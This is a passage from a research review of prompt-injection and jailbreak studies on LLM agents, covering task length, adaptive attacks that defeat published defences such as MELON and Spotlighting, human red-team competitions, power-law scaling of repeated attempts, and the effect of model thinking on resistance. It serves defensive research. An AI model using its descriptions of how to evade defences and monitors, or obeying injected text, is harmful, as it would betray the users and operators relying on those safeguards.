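Half of the 42 false permissions that Chu traced followed a remark by someone who had no authority to approve the action. This suggests that an outsider could exploit summaries. If the supplier's email said that sharing the price comparison was fine, the agent might ignore that remark at step 2 but find it recorded as an approval in its own notes at step 7. Chu didn't test deliberate attacks of this kind, and both models are small.

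### A longer attack or a longer task?

AgentLAB varies the number of turns an attacker can use, and AgentCanary spreads attacks over several sessions. Neither varies the length of the user's task while keeping the attack the same, so they don't show that a ten-step task is riskier than a two-step one.

*Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) has the same problem. It tested tool-chaining attacks by malicious users on an agent running GPT-5.1. Without a defence, the success rate rose from 89.7% for attacks of one or two turns to 100% for those of five or more. But the number of turns measures the length of the attack rather than the length of the task, and the longer attacks also had different goals.

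Few studies hold the attack fixed and vary the task. The most direct test comes from Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where You Inject Matters*. They gave coding agents one, two to three, or four to five programming tasks to complete in a single run, and planted the same set of malicious instructions in the files. Counting only runs in which the agent read the planted text, the attack succeeded as follows:

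| Length of the user's task | Attack success | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| One programming task | 23.8% | 20.7–27.2% |
| Two to three | 12.2% | 10.5–14.1% |
| Four to five | 10.7% | 9.3–12.1% |

Agents were less than half as likely to obey a planted instruction during the longest runs, possibly because a single planted instruction stands out less among many legitimate ones. The groups also contained different programming tasks, which may account for some of the difference.

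Longer tasks can still be riskier overall. In the formula for small chances, the test measured p, the risk each time the agent reads planted text, but a longer task can also raise n, the number of times that happens. If the readings were independent, three at 10.7% each would give a total risk of 29%, more than one reading at 23.8%. Two would give only 20%. A longer task therefore helps an attacker who can plant text in several places the agent will visit, but may hinder an attacker who can plant it in only one place.

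An attacker needs the agent to reach the planted text and then obey it. Guo and colleagues count only the injections that agents read, so their results don't include the chance that an agent never reaches one. *MobileProbe* (2026) tested agents that operate phone apps and placed injections at points that other agents had visited. The agents under test missed between 10.8% and 15.7% of these injections.

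Agents are more likely to finish a task without reaching an injection if it comes late. In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, Rashidi (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini on 20 office tasks, placing the same kind of attack in the result of the first, second or third tool call. The attack succeeded in 60% of runs at the first position, 20% at the second and 10% at the third. At each of the later two positions, the agent finished without reaching the injection in 13 of 20 runs. When it did reach the injection, the attack succeeded in 12 of 18 runs at the first position, 4 of 7 at the second and 2 of 7 at the third. These numbers are too small to show whether the agent became more resistant later in the task.

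Larger tests give conflicting results on timing. *ToolHazard* (2026) reports that injections worked better when the agent encountered them earlier. Guo and colleagues varied the order in which GPT-5.4 read four sources, over 1,440 runs, and found little difference. The attack succeeded 6.8% of the time when it was in the source read first and 4.9% when it was in the source read last, with overlapping margins of error.

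The kind of text an instruction appears in seems to matter more than its position in the sequence. GPT-5.4 was 2.6 times as likely to obey an instruction in a project's documentation as the same instruction in a code or data file. In *CARI* (2026), an identical instruction succeeded against GPT-5.4-mini 8.9% of the time in an existing file, 35.6% in a log from the running program, and 93.3% in diagnostic feedback. An agent that only reads files may never see such feedback, but one that also runs and repairs the program will. Longer tasks may therefore be riskier partly because they expose the agent to sources whose instructions it is more likely to follow.

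Comparing long and short runs can be misleading. In *AgentDyn* (2026), attacks on GPT-4o succeeded most often in runs of about six steps. But a successful hijacking can add steps to a run, and the agent also did worst at its own task in the longest runs. *INFUSE* (2026), which covers 26,220 attack runs on 19 models, warns that its tasks differ in difficulty and in which attacks fit them, so comparing tasks can't isolate a cause.

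### Chances to notice the attack

Dividing an attack into steps has a cost for the attacker, because the agent can refuse at any of them. If an attack needs k steps and the agent independently goes along with each one with probability q, then

chance that the whole attack succeeds = q^k.

If each step has a 90% chance of succeeding (q = 90%), a three-step attack succeeds 73% of the time and an eight-step attack 43%. This calculation assumes that a refusal ends the attempt. In AgentLAB, the attacker can rephrase a refused request and try again, which may be why tool-chaining attacks on Qwen-3 succeeded 96% of the time even though they took 8.5 turns on average.

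Earlier steps can also provide evidence about later ones. Opening the price comparison and looking up an outside address are each normal, but together they make the next email suspicious. Wang and colleagues trained a monitor to keep notes on security-relevant events and check each action before the agent carried it out. It usually flagged the attack at the harmful action or within a turn of it, and sometimes earlier. With the monitor, attacks succeeded at most 10% of the time at any length, including attacks of up to 24 turns. A system can therefore learn to recognise a long attack from its steps, although this monitor was a separate model trained for the purpose.

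Agents don't reliably reject injections openly, even when they don't obey them. In Guo and colleagues' office and everyday tasks, GPT-5.4 ignored 67% of the injections it didn't obey and openly rejected the other 33%. GPT-4o openly rejected fewer than 1% of those it didn't obey. Ignoring an injection prevents the immediate harm, but the user gets no warning, and the planted text stays in the agent's context, where it could affect later steps or the next summary.

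An agent that notices an attack may not be able to undo the damage. If the agent realises at step 10 that it has been tricked, it can warn the manager and correct its notes, but it can't take back the prices it emailed at step 9.

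## How much does an attacker gain by adapting and trying again?

Developers often test a defence by replaying attacks that other people have published. These static attacks take little effort to run, and everyone can use the same set. But the developers may have designed the defence around those attacks or trained the model on similar ones. A real attacker who fails with a published attack can also write a new one.

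Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, put 12 published defences through harder tests. Most of these defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero. They worked in four ways:

- **Prompting:** extra text in the prompt marks which parts to trust, or repeats the user's request after the untrusted material.
- **Training:** the developers train the model on examples of attacks.
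- **Filtering:** a separate classifier looks for attacks in the model's input or output.
- **Secret checks:** the software runs a test that the attacker doesn't know about. For example, it asks a model to repeat a secret word and ignore the untrusted text, and treats a failure as a sign of an injection.

The researchers attacked each defence in rounds, keeping the most promising attacks from each round and using the results to write better ones. Some attacks used the target's internals to choose tokens, and others trained an attacking model by reinforcement learning. In a third kind, which they call search, a model repeatedly rewrote its best attempts. They also held a competition in which people tried to break the defences for $20,000 in prizes.

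Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. The table compares a standard static injection with the search attack by the share of AgentDojo benchmark scenarios in which each succeeded. The search attack could query the target up to 800 times per scenario.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, search |
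|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (marks text) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the request) | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON (secret check) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

GPT-5 Mini resisted the static injection even with no defence, so any defence added to it, even a useless one, would have scored perfectly on a static test. When the attacker searched for an injection that worked, PromptGuard made no difference to GPT-5 Mini, while Spotlighting and PIGuard seemed to help. But PIGuard also cut the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed from 74% to 39%.

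Successful attacks often bypassed the defence's strategy. Prompt Sandwiching, for example, puts more emphasis on the user's task. That does little against one injection, which presented the attacker's action as a step the agent had to complete before it could do the user's task.

The MELON defence runs the model a second time, replacing the user's request with a request to summarise the tool results. If the model makes the same tool call in both runs, MELON treats the call as the result of an injection. A search-based attack with no information about how MELON works succeeded in 76% of scenarios on Llama 3.3 70B. When given a description of the defence, the attacker wrote instructions that applied only in the run with the user's actual request, and the success rate rose to 95%.

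These tests favored the attacker, who had plenty of computing power and could see the filters' confidence scores. Nasr and colleagues also left out agents that commit to a plan before reading any outside text, because that design would almost always make the attack fail.

### People against automated search

People and the search attack both tried 29 of the scenarios. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while search succeeded in 69%. However, this compares a crowd of up to 500 people with a single run of the search. Three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and search did better than the other two. Much of the crowd's advantage may therefore come from many independent starts, which an attacker could imitate by running the search several times.

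The success rate per attempt is a poor measure of a defence when the attackers vary this much in skill. In the competition, participants succeeded more often against Gemini 2.5 Flash with the Spotlighting defence (43.7% of attempts) than without it (28.8%), but less often against Grok 4 with the defence (2.7%) than without it (10.9%).

### How much of the gain comes from adapting?

The defences in those tests protected models from 2025 or earlier. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), the red-team study that found Fable 5.1 less robust than Fable 5, compared four kinds of automated jailbreak on 7,826 harmful requests. It counted a jailbreak as successful only if at least four of five judge models rated the response harmful.

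| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search, which expands the most promising prompts | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Repeated rewriting after each refusal | 7.66% | 4.70% | not tested |
| One persuasive rewording, with no feedback | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Static obfuscation, such as ciphers | 0.17% | 0.04% | not tested |

The two adaptive attacks produced 76% of the confirmed jailbreaks on Opus 4.8 and 92% of those on Fable 5. Static obfuscation almost never worked in about 47,000 attempts on each model.

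The rates aren't quite comparable, because one tree search "attempt" covers several prompts over up to three rounds, while each obfuscated prompt counts separately. Each request had six obfuscated versions. Even if every success had been on a different request, obfuscation would have broken only 1% of the requests on Opus 4.8, so tree search still succeeded at least eight times as often.

But learning from refusals may explain only part of that difference. About half of the tree-search successes on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 came in the first round, when the attacker had little or no feedback. On Fable 5.1, a single persuasive rewording worked almost as often as the full tree search. Tree search also benefits from trying several prompts and from disguising the request in a plausible context, which a cipher doesn't do.

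Fable 5 resisted tree search better than Opus 4.8 mostly because it more often returned no response. It responded to only 56% of the adversarial prompts across the tree-search and persuasion tests, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8. When Franco counted only the attempts that got a response, tree search succeeded 9.7% of the time on Fable 5 and 10.1% on Opus 4.8. The comparison with Fable 5.1 is less certain because its tests used a newer attacking model.

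### A public competition

Gray Swan AI ran the largest test with human attackers, a public competition on indirect prompt injection. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, most of them with thinking off. About 3% of the attempts succeeded.

The participants wrote text for a place that an outsider might control, such as an email or a code comment. They could see the conversation up to that point and knew which harmful action they had to get the agent to take. In most scenarios, the agent's final reply also had to hide what had happened. After each attempt, participants saw how the agent responded and could revise the text.

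Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. In about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5, participants succeeded in 13 of 37 scenarios despite the low rate, and on Gemini 2.5 Pro they succeeded in all 37.

For every model, the number of successes grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. But participants may not have kept finding new weaknesses at a steady rate, because the researchers removed only exact duplicates, so anyone could change a few words of a successful attack and score again. In one case, 63 nearly identical attacks worked on nine models and in 21 of the researchers' 41 scenarios.

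Dziemian and colleagues then replayed 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. The attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. An attacker who can break a robust model therefore has a good chance of breaking many others without adapting further.

### Success within k attempts

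The formula for how small chances add up also applies to repeated attempts. If an attacker makes k independent attempts at a scenario, each with probability p of success, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Researchers average this chance over many scenarios.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports this measure for a benchmark based on a later round of the Gray Swan competition. The benchmark has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks that had worked well across several models. The attacks are fixed, so the results show how much an attacker gains from extra tries without adapting to the target. The last column gives the formula's prediction if every attempt in every scenario has the same chance of success.

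| Model | One attempt | Within 15 attempts | Predicted within 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 38% |

Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards, but it tested the others through their public services, which may include such safeguards. The 0.2% single-attempt rate for Opus 5 is also rounded. The true rate could be anywhere between 0.15% and 0.25%, so the prediction could be as low as 2.2%.

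The measured rates are lower than the predictions because some scenarios are harder than others. Suppose that GPT-5.6 Sol is completely safe in 78% of scenarios and vulnerable in the other 22%, where each attempt succeeds 14% of the time. Its average on one attempt is then 22% × 14% = 3.1%. Within 15 attempts, the attacker would break about 90% of the vulnerable scenarios, or 20% of the total, which matches the measured figure. With 200 attempts, the attacker would still break at most 22% of scenarios, but would break almost all of them if each attempt had the same 3.1% chance in every scenario.

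Anthropic also tested its models against stronger attackers, with up to 200 attempts per scenario. The table gives the results with thinking on and no extra safeguards. The last column again assumes that every attempt had the same chance of success.

| Setting and model | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, Opus 4.8 | 200 | 7.03% | 23 of 40 | 40 |
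| Coding, Opus 5 | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 27 |
| Computer use, Opus 4.8 | 200 | 7.14% | 7 of 14 | 14 |
| Computer use, Opus 5 | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 9 |
| Browser, Opus 4.8 | 10 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 126 |
| Browser, Opus 5 | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 41 |

Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded at almost the same rate per attempt in coding and computer use. But they succeeded at least once in about a third of the coding scenarios and in only one of the 14 computer-use scenarios, which accounted for all 15 or so computer-use successes. A developer therefore can't work out from the rate per attempt alone how many scenarios are vulnerable.

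Adaptation may concentrate the successes even more in certain scenarios. Once an attacker finds an injection that works in one scenario, repeating it adds successes without breaking a new scenario. The attacker had practiced directly against the target in computer use, while in coding it had trained on earlier models.

### Where power laws come from

The Best-of-N attack makes small random changes to a refused prompt until one version works. The average success rate over many prompts appears to follow a power law in the number of attempts, k:

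−log(average success within k attempts) ≈ a × k^(−b).

Here a and b are constants that depend on the model. Once most prompts have succeeded, the left side is roughly the share that haven't, so the law describes how slowly that share shrinks.

The power law is surprising because, for a single prompt, the probability that every attempt fails falls exponentially, which is much faster. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, the probability that all of them fail is 35% after 10 attempts and 0.003% after 100.

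Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, show that a power law can arise from averaging over easy and hard prompts. In a simple case, the prompts' chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average chance that all k attempts fail is then

∫₀¹ (1 − p)^k dp = 1 / (k + 1).

So 10% of prompts remain unbroken after 9 attempts, 1% after 99 and 0.1% after 999. The easy prompts break early, so those left are mostly very hard to break. Each prompt's chance of remaining unbroken still falls exponentially, but the average across prompts falls much more slowly.

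More generally, they prove that a power law with exponent b appears at large k when the density of prompts with success chance p is proportional to p^(b − 1) as p approaches 0. They also prove the converse under mild conditions. A smaller b means more of the prompts are extremely hard. To reduce the unbroken share to a tenth of its value, an attacker needs ten times as many attempts if b is 1 and a hundred times as many if b is 0.5.

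Data from 159 HarmBench prompts fitted this explanation. Success on Llama 3 8B rose faster than any power law. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that every prompt succeeded on that model within the available attempts, so no extremely hard prompts slowed the rise in the average success rate.

### Where the power laws break down

A power law fitted to the first few attempts can underestimate how often a persistent attacker succeeds. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, made up to 10,000 attempts on each of 400 harmful prompts, using small open models. The exponent rose from about 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 at several hundred. Doubling the number of attempts succeeds on 7% of the prompts that had so far failed when the exponent is 0.1, and on 75% when it is 2.

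Biroli attributes this to extremely hard prompts being rarer than a power law requires. Across prompts, the logarithm of the success rate roughly follows a bell curve, so the number of prompts falls off faster at the hard end. A formula based on this idea, fitted to 100 attempts per prompt, predicted the share of prompts still unbroken after up to 10,000 attempts, typically to within a factor of 1.2. An earlier formula that assumes a fixed exponent was off by a factor of 1.7 to 2.

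With even more attempts, the average starts to fall exponentially. Other researchers had reported this as a change in the scaling law, but Biroli attributes it to the limited number of prompts in the test. Eventually almost all the remaining failures come from the single hardest prompt, and the average follows that prompt's exponential curve. The exponential fall began later in larger sets of prompts.

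The absolute success rates in this study are unreliable, because a human check found that only 14% of the responses the main judge model flagged were harmful. But the exponent still rose with a stricter judge. The formula covers repeated random changes to a prompt, and an attacker who learns from each failure may progress differently.

### Do real attackers get this many tries?

Anthropic argues that its adaptive tests give attackers advantages they usually lack. Real attackers don't know exactly how a company has set up its agent, so they can't optimise against it, and repeated attempts make detection more likely. Dziemian and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because participants could see the conversation and knew the exact tool call they needed.

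This is a good reason not to read the rates as forecasts for an attack on a particular company. Someone who plants an injection in a supplier's email may get only one try and never learn why it failed. Tests on working products should give better estimates. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan has repeated its competition several times and now offers rewards for injections that work against the software companies use to run their agents.

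But many companies use the same models and coding agents, so an attacker can set up a copy and test injections on it without alerting the target. In the scenarios that search broke in the tests by Nasr and colleagues, it usually needed fewer than about 100 queries to find its first success. The attack may be less reliable on the real system, but in the public competition, injections often transferred even between different models.

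A user trying to jailbreak a model has fewer of these problems, because they talk to the deployed model directly, see its refusals and can try again. However, the provider may notice and close their account.

An attacker who doesn't need to hijack a particular agent can also get many tries from a single injection. Anthropic notes that one injection on a public web page can reach every agent that reads the page. If 10,000 agents read it and each has a 0.2% chance of obeying, the attacker can expect to hijack 20 of them without ever revising the page. That expected number is the same whether or not the agents' failures are independent.

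## Against the same attacker, does a thinking model resist better?

The most direct way to measure the effect of thinking is to run the same model against the same attacker with thinking on and then off. Anthropic has published several of these comparisons for prompt injection. Thinking cut the attack success rate by more than half in some of them and nearly doubled it in one.

### Three models in three settings

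The earlier figures for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 all had thinking on. In the same July 2026 system card, Anthropic also reports results with thinking off, again without extra safeguards and with 200 attempts per scenario in coding and computer use and 10 in the browser. The attacks came from different sources:

- **Coding:** Gray Swan trained Shade, its automated attack tool, on the test scenarios against earlier Claude models, and then ran it unchanged against the newer ones.
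- **Computer use:** the agent worked through a graphical interface, and Shade practised directly on the test cases.
- **Browser use:** professional red-teamers supplied the injections.

The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded, followed by the number of scenarios where at least one did. Some of the July figures were mislabelled, so the coding and computer-use results for Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 come from the corrected set that Anthropic published in September with Claude Fable 5.1.

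| Model and setting | Thinking on | Thinking off |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, coding | 7.03% (23 of 40) | 17.44% (38 of 40) |
| Opus 4.8, computer use | 7.14% (7 of 14) | 6.21% (9 of 14) |
| Opus 4.8, browser | 31.5% (81 of 129) | 17.8% (60 of 129) |
| Opus 5, coding | 2.68% (27 of 40) | 3.61% (29 of 40) |
| Opus 5, computer use | 0.18% (1 of 14) | 3.57% (4 of 14) |
| Opus 5, browser | 3.70% (11 of 129) | 4.30% (15 of 129) |
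| Sonnet 5, coding | 0.3% (7 of 40) | 0.15% (4 of 40) |
| Sonnet 5, computer use | 2.25% (4 of 14) | 4.86% (7 of 14) |
| Sonnet 5, browser | 0.93% (9 of 129) | 1.01% (7 of 129) |

In six of the nine pairs, fewer attempts succeeded with thinking on, though some of the differences are tiny. Thinking made Opus 4.8 much harder to attack in coding but much easier to attack in a browser. In computer use, slightly more attempts succeeded with thinking on, but they succeeded in fewer scenarios.

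### The runs with the wrong label

The July card wrongly suggested that thinking made no difference to Opus 5's resistance to attacks in computer use, listing attack success rates of 0.54% with thinking and 0.39% without it. Gray Swan later found that the runs labelled "without thinking" had used adaptive thinking, in which the model decides how much to reason. Anthropic's API had started turning this on by default for its newest models, and the test software hadn't turned it off. With thinking actually off, the rate was 3.57%, about 20 times the corrected rate with thinking on.

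The error affected only the Claude 5 models, so the coding and computer-use pairs for Opus 4.8 still stand.

The mislabelled runs still show how much two runs with thinking enabled can differ. For Sonnet 5 in computer use, the attack succeeded 2.25% of the time in the run with thinking on and 6.04% in the run with adaptive thinking. Sonnet 5 may have seldom chosen to think in the second run, or results may vary this much between runs by chance. If results do vary that much, the gap between 2.25% and the corrected thinking-off rate of 4.86% could also be chance.

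Another problem with the coding figures for Opus 5 is that the older Opus 4.8 answered 57% of the requests that got a valid response in the September tests. A classifier sent Opus 4.8 the requests that looked like hacking, as it does for customers. This probably explains why the success rate with thinking on rose from 0.56% in July to 2.68% in September. The difference between 2.68% and 3.61% may also partly reflect thinking's effect on Opus 4.8. None of Sonnet 5's requests went to another model.

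The browser results are also open to some doubt. Anthropic ran that test in Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, and stated in September that users can't disable thinking there. Its correction doesn't mention the July browser figures. The large gap for Opus 4.8 suggests that the setting changed something, but nobody outside Anthropic can tell exactly what "without thinking" meant in those runs.

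### How much could be chance?

The coding test has 8,000 attempts per row and the computer-use test has 2,800, but attempts in the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent attempts would. In the computer-use test, all five successful attacks against Opus 5 with thinking on came from a single scenario.

As a rough check, one computer-use scenario going from never broken to always broken could move the average across all 14 by 7.1 percentage points, more than any of the computer-use gaps in the table. The same change in one scenario could move the coding average by 2.5 points and the browser average by 0.8.

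Opus 4.8's gaps in coding and browser use are much harder to attribute to a few odd scenarios. The attacker broke 15 more coding scenarios with thinking off, but 21 more browser scenarios with thinking on. The two best-supported differences in the table are therefore in opposite directions.

Statisticians have a formula for how much information repeated attempts carry. If there are N attempts in total, m in each scenario, then

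effective number of attempts = N / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ],

where ρ is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between scenarios. It is the same ratio as the read-time share that Jia and colleagues measured. If ρ is 0, every attempt counts in full. If ρ is 1, all the attempts in a scenario together count as one.

With thinking off, 100 of the 2,800 attempts against Opus 5 in computer use succeeded, all in four of the 14 scenarios. If the successes were spread evenly over those four, ρ would be about 0.09, and any other spread would make it larger. The 2,800 attempts are therefore worth at most 144 independent ones, and the 3.57% success rate has a margin of error of about 3 points either way. The rate with thinking on, 0.18%, is just outside that margin. Clearly, thinking mattered in a few of these scenarios, but 14 scenarios are too few to say how much it would matter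 in computer use generally.

### A stronger attacker changes the answer

Gray Swan also built a stronger version of Shade for coding by training it for longer and on more varied attacks. It used the same 40 scenarios.

| Model | Thinking on | Thinking off |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 90.93% (40 of 40) | 84.94% (40 of 40) |
| Sonnet 5 | 19.47% (36 of 40) | 40.30% (40 of 40) |

Both results contradict those from the older attacker, where thinking seemed to help Opus 5 a little and hurt Sonnet 5 a little. The older Sonnet 5 result was weak evidence because it rested on about two dozen successful attacks with thinking on and one dozen with it off. The new gap of 21 points is equivalent to more than eight whole scenarios. A weak attacker can succeed so rarely that a real benefit from thinking doesn't show up.

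The attacker usually succeeded against Opus 5, which resisted 9% of attempts with thinking on and 15% with thinking off. The difference is only two or three scenarios, and some of the answers may again have come from Opus 4.8.

Even Sonnet 5's improvement would do little against an attacker who can keep trying. Thinking halved the attack's success rate per attempt, but Shade still succeeded in 36 of the 40 scenarios within 200 attempts.

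Anthropic calls this a highly permissive test, so the 90.93% isn't a forecast. But the test's permissiveness doesn't explain why thinking would help one model and not the other, since both faced the same attacker.

### Why might the effect change direction?

Neither system card isolates a cause, but the figures fit some explanations better than others.

The attacks may have suited one mode better than the other. If red-teamers developed the browser injections by watching a model think, and kept the ones that swayed its reasoning, those injections would work better with thinking on. Anthropic says the attacks in the later, September version of the browser test came from tests against Opus 4.7, but not whether that model had thinking on. It also doesn't say whether Shade practised separately in each mode for the computer-use test.

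The kind of injection may also matter. When Jia and colleagues replayed agent tasks with thinking on and off, thinking helped one small model far more against a fake user message than against an open command to ignore its instructions. The coding, computer-use and browser tests may contain different mixtures of such attacks, so differences between their results may partly reflect how the attacks are written.

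Another explanation is that thinking makes an agent better at whatever it has decided to do, including the attacker's task. This may apply to weak models that can't complete an attack without reasoning first. It seems less likely for Opus 4.8, a strong model that the attacker hijacked more often in coding when it wasn't thinking. The number of ordinary tasks the agents completed in each mode would help test this explanation, but the cards don't report it.

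Anthropic chose browser scenarios in which the model always sees the attack, so the browser result probably can't be explained by the possibility that an agent that thinks visits more pages and comes across more injections.

Training is the best-fitting explanation for Opus 5's results in computer use. With thinking off, successful attempts fell from 174 against Opus 4.8 to 100 against Opus 5, while with thinking on they fell from 200 to 5. If Anthropic mostly kept thinking on while training Opus 5 to resist injections, much of that resistance might not carry over when thinking is off. This is a guess based on only a few scenarios, but a developer could test it by checking which mode the training used.

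### The model usually matters more than the mode

In July, with thinking on for both models and no fallback to an older model, attacks succeeded 92% less often on Opus 5 than on Opus 4.8 in coding and 88% less often in the browser. Turning thinking on for Opus 4.8 reduced the attack success rate by 60% in coding but raised it in the browser.

A company that wants a more robust agent would therefore usually gain more by choosing a different model than by changing the thinking setting. The exception is computer use, where Opus 5, the newer model, was much safer only with thinking on.

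Newer models aren't always safer. Claude Mythos 5, a restricted-access model of the same generation as Opus 5, had a browser attack success rate of 29.7% with thinking on, almost as high as Opus 4.8's. Sonnet 5 had a lower rate than both in that test.

The coding comparison between generations probably makes the newer models look more resistant than they are, because the attacker, Shade, had been tuned against older ones. After Gray Swan improved Shade, it succeeded in every scenario against Opus 5. Some of the apparent progress may therefore only reflect attacks that had not yet been adapted to the newer models.

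Results for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, are also mixed. According to *Claude Opus 4.6*, an article on that model's security, thinking raised the success rate of certain indirect injections from 14.8% to 21.7%. Coding attacks failed in every condition, so those results can't show whether thinking helps. VentureBeat reports that an attack on the same model through a graphical interface, with thinking on, succeeded on the first attempt 17.8% of the time. Success rates differed more across these settings than with thinking on or off.

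### Models that always think

Researchers can no longer test some of the newest models with thinking off. Anthropic doesn't let API customers disable thinking on Fable 5.1, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has no setting to turn it off. Researchers can only compare different levels of effort on these models.

Tests on a finished product can be a poor measure of a model's own resistance. The older Shade attacker succeeded in 9.26% of its coding attempts against Fable 5.1, but Opus 4.8 had answered 95% of the requests that got a valid response. No attack succeeded among the requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, which numbered 369 with the older attacker and 2,826 with the stronger one.

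The requests behind those zeros weren't a random sample. The classifier removes requests that look like hacking, and a coding injection that asks for something dangerous is more likely to look that way, so Fable 5.1 may have received the easier attacks. To find out, researchers would have to turn the fallback off and give Fable 5.1 all the attacks.

Gray Swan's benchmark of fixed attacks compares models from different developers, but every model ran with thinking on, so it doesn't show whether thinking helps any of them resist. The September version has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. Within 15 attempts, an attacker would succeed in 1.0% of cases against Fable 5.1, 4.8% against Opus 5 and 9.2% against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most robust model from another developer. Most of the others were between 24% and 53%. Anthropic describes Opus 5.5 as similar to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt-injection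 test it reports, but that overall verdict doesn't compare results with and without thinking either.

Fewer tests compare effort levels. Tests on GPT-5.6-Terra and GPT-5-mini showed mostly small or unclear effects. The benefits were larger for o1, but they came mainly from arithmetic tasks.

### Detectors that think

Every detector in *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* did better with thinking off, though none could reason for long. This is surprising because thinking should help more easily when a model only inspects text for attacks. Such a model has no user's task to finish, and it can't carry out the attacker's instructions by calling a tool.

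A follow-up could test the same detectors on the same prompts with reasoning budgets of 4,000, 16,000 and 64,000 tokens. It should report missed attacks and false alarms separately, since a detector that reasons for longer might simply flag more prompts of every kind.

### An experiment that could settle it

The main weakness of nearly all these comparisons is that the attacker doesn't adapt to the thinking setting. If an attacker trains against one mode and then runs unchanged against the other, the second mode may look safer only because the attacks weren't designed for it.

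A decisive experiment would take one model, run it at several levels of effort, and train a fresh attacker at each level. The researchers would then test every attacker at every level. Here are some invented attack success rates for the simplest version, with two levels:

| | Model at low effort | Model at high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker trained at low effort | 40% | 20% |
| Attacker trained at high effort | 30% | 38% |

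In this example, almost all of the benefit of high effort disappears once the attacker adapts. An attacker who trains against the high-effort model succeeds 38% of the time, compared with 40% for the first attacker at low effort. Someone who tested only the first attacker would report that high effort halves the risk. If the adapted attacker succeeded 20% of the time instead, the benefit would be real.

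The human red-teaming of o1-preview came close to this design, because people attacked the model separately at each level of compute. They needed more attempts at the highest level than at the lowest, which suggests that some of the benefit remains when attackers adapt. But the exercise tested jailbreaks on a model from 2024 and didn't cover agents that read hostile web pages.

A new version would have to decide whether to give each attacker the same number of queries or the same amount of money. A query to a model at high effort costs more and takes longer, so an attacker with the same money gets fewer tries against it. This is a real advantage for the defender that a comparison by number of queries would not show, so the researchers could report both comparisons. They should also train several attackers at each effort level, because one attacker may do better than another by luck.

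Some of the other requirements follow from problems in the published tests. The researchers should record how many reasoning tokens the model used in every run. This would have exposed the mislabelled runs at once, and it would show whether an attack had cut the reasoning short. They should switch off any fallback to another model. They should measure how well the agent does its ordinary work at each level, so that an agent that fails at everything doesn't count as secure. And they should score the attackers on both the scenarios they trained on and new ones.

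Using more scenarios with fewer attempts in each would also help. With ρ at 0.09, as in the computer-use example, 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios give about as much information as 410 independent attempts. The same 8,000 attempts, divided into 20 in each of 400 scenarios, give about as much as 2,900. Writing 400 realistic scenarios takes far more work than rerunning 40, which may be why the published tests use few scenarios with many attempts in each.

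## What protection does not depend on the model thinking well?

If an attacker can steer, prolong or shorten a model's reasoning, developers need protection that still works when the reasoning goes wrong. In the earlier office manager example, such protection would stop the agent from emailing the price comparison to an outsider, even if planted text had led it to conclude that the manager wanted this.

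The software around the agent can check where data came from, keep separate notes on risk during a long run, or use classifiers to inspect what the agent reads and does.

| Protection | What it checks | Main cost | How an attacker might respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-origin rules | Whether an address, account number or other sensitive value came from a trusted source | Blocks tasks that need such a value from untrusted text | Cause harm without supplying such a value |
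| Separate risk memory | Whether an action looks dangerous given the whole run so far | An extra model and some wrongly blocked tasks | Give a false but plausible explanation |
| Input and action classifiers | Whether incoming text looks like an injection, and whether an action goes beyond the user's request | False alarms | Search for text and actions that both classifiers accept |

### Rules on where data came from

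Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *ROPE*, describe a defence that ignores whether text looks malicious and checks who supplied it. In one of their test tasks, the user says that Lily has emailed a link to a shared document. The agent has to download the document, summarise it and email the summary to her. ROPE handles this in four steps:

1. Before any task, the developers list the tools that can change something or send data out, and the inputs through which an attacker could do harm. For email, these inputs are the recipients. By default, a recipient's address must appear in the user's request or in material from a source the user named.
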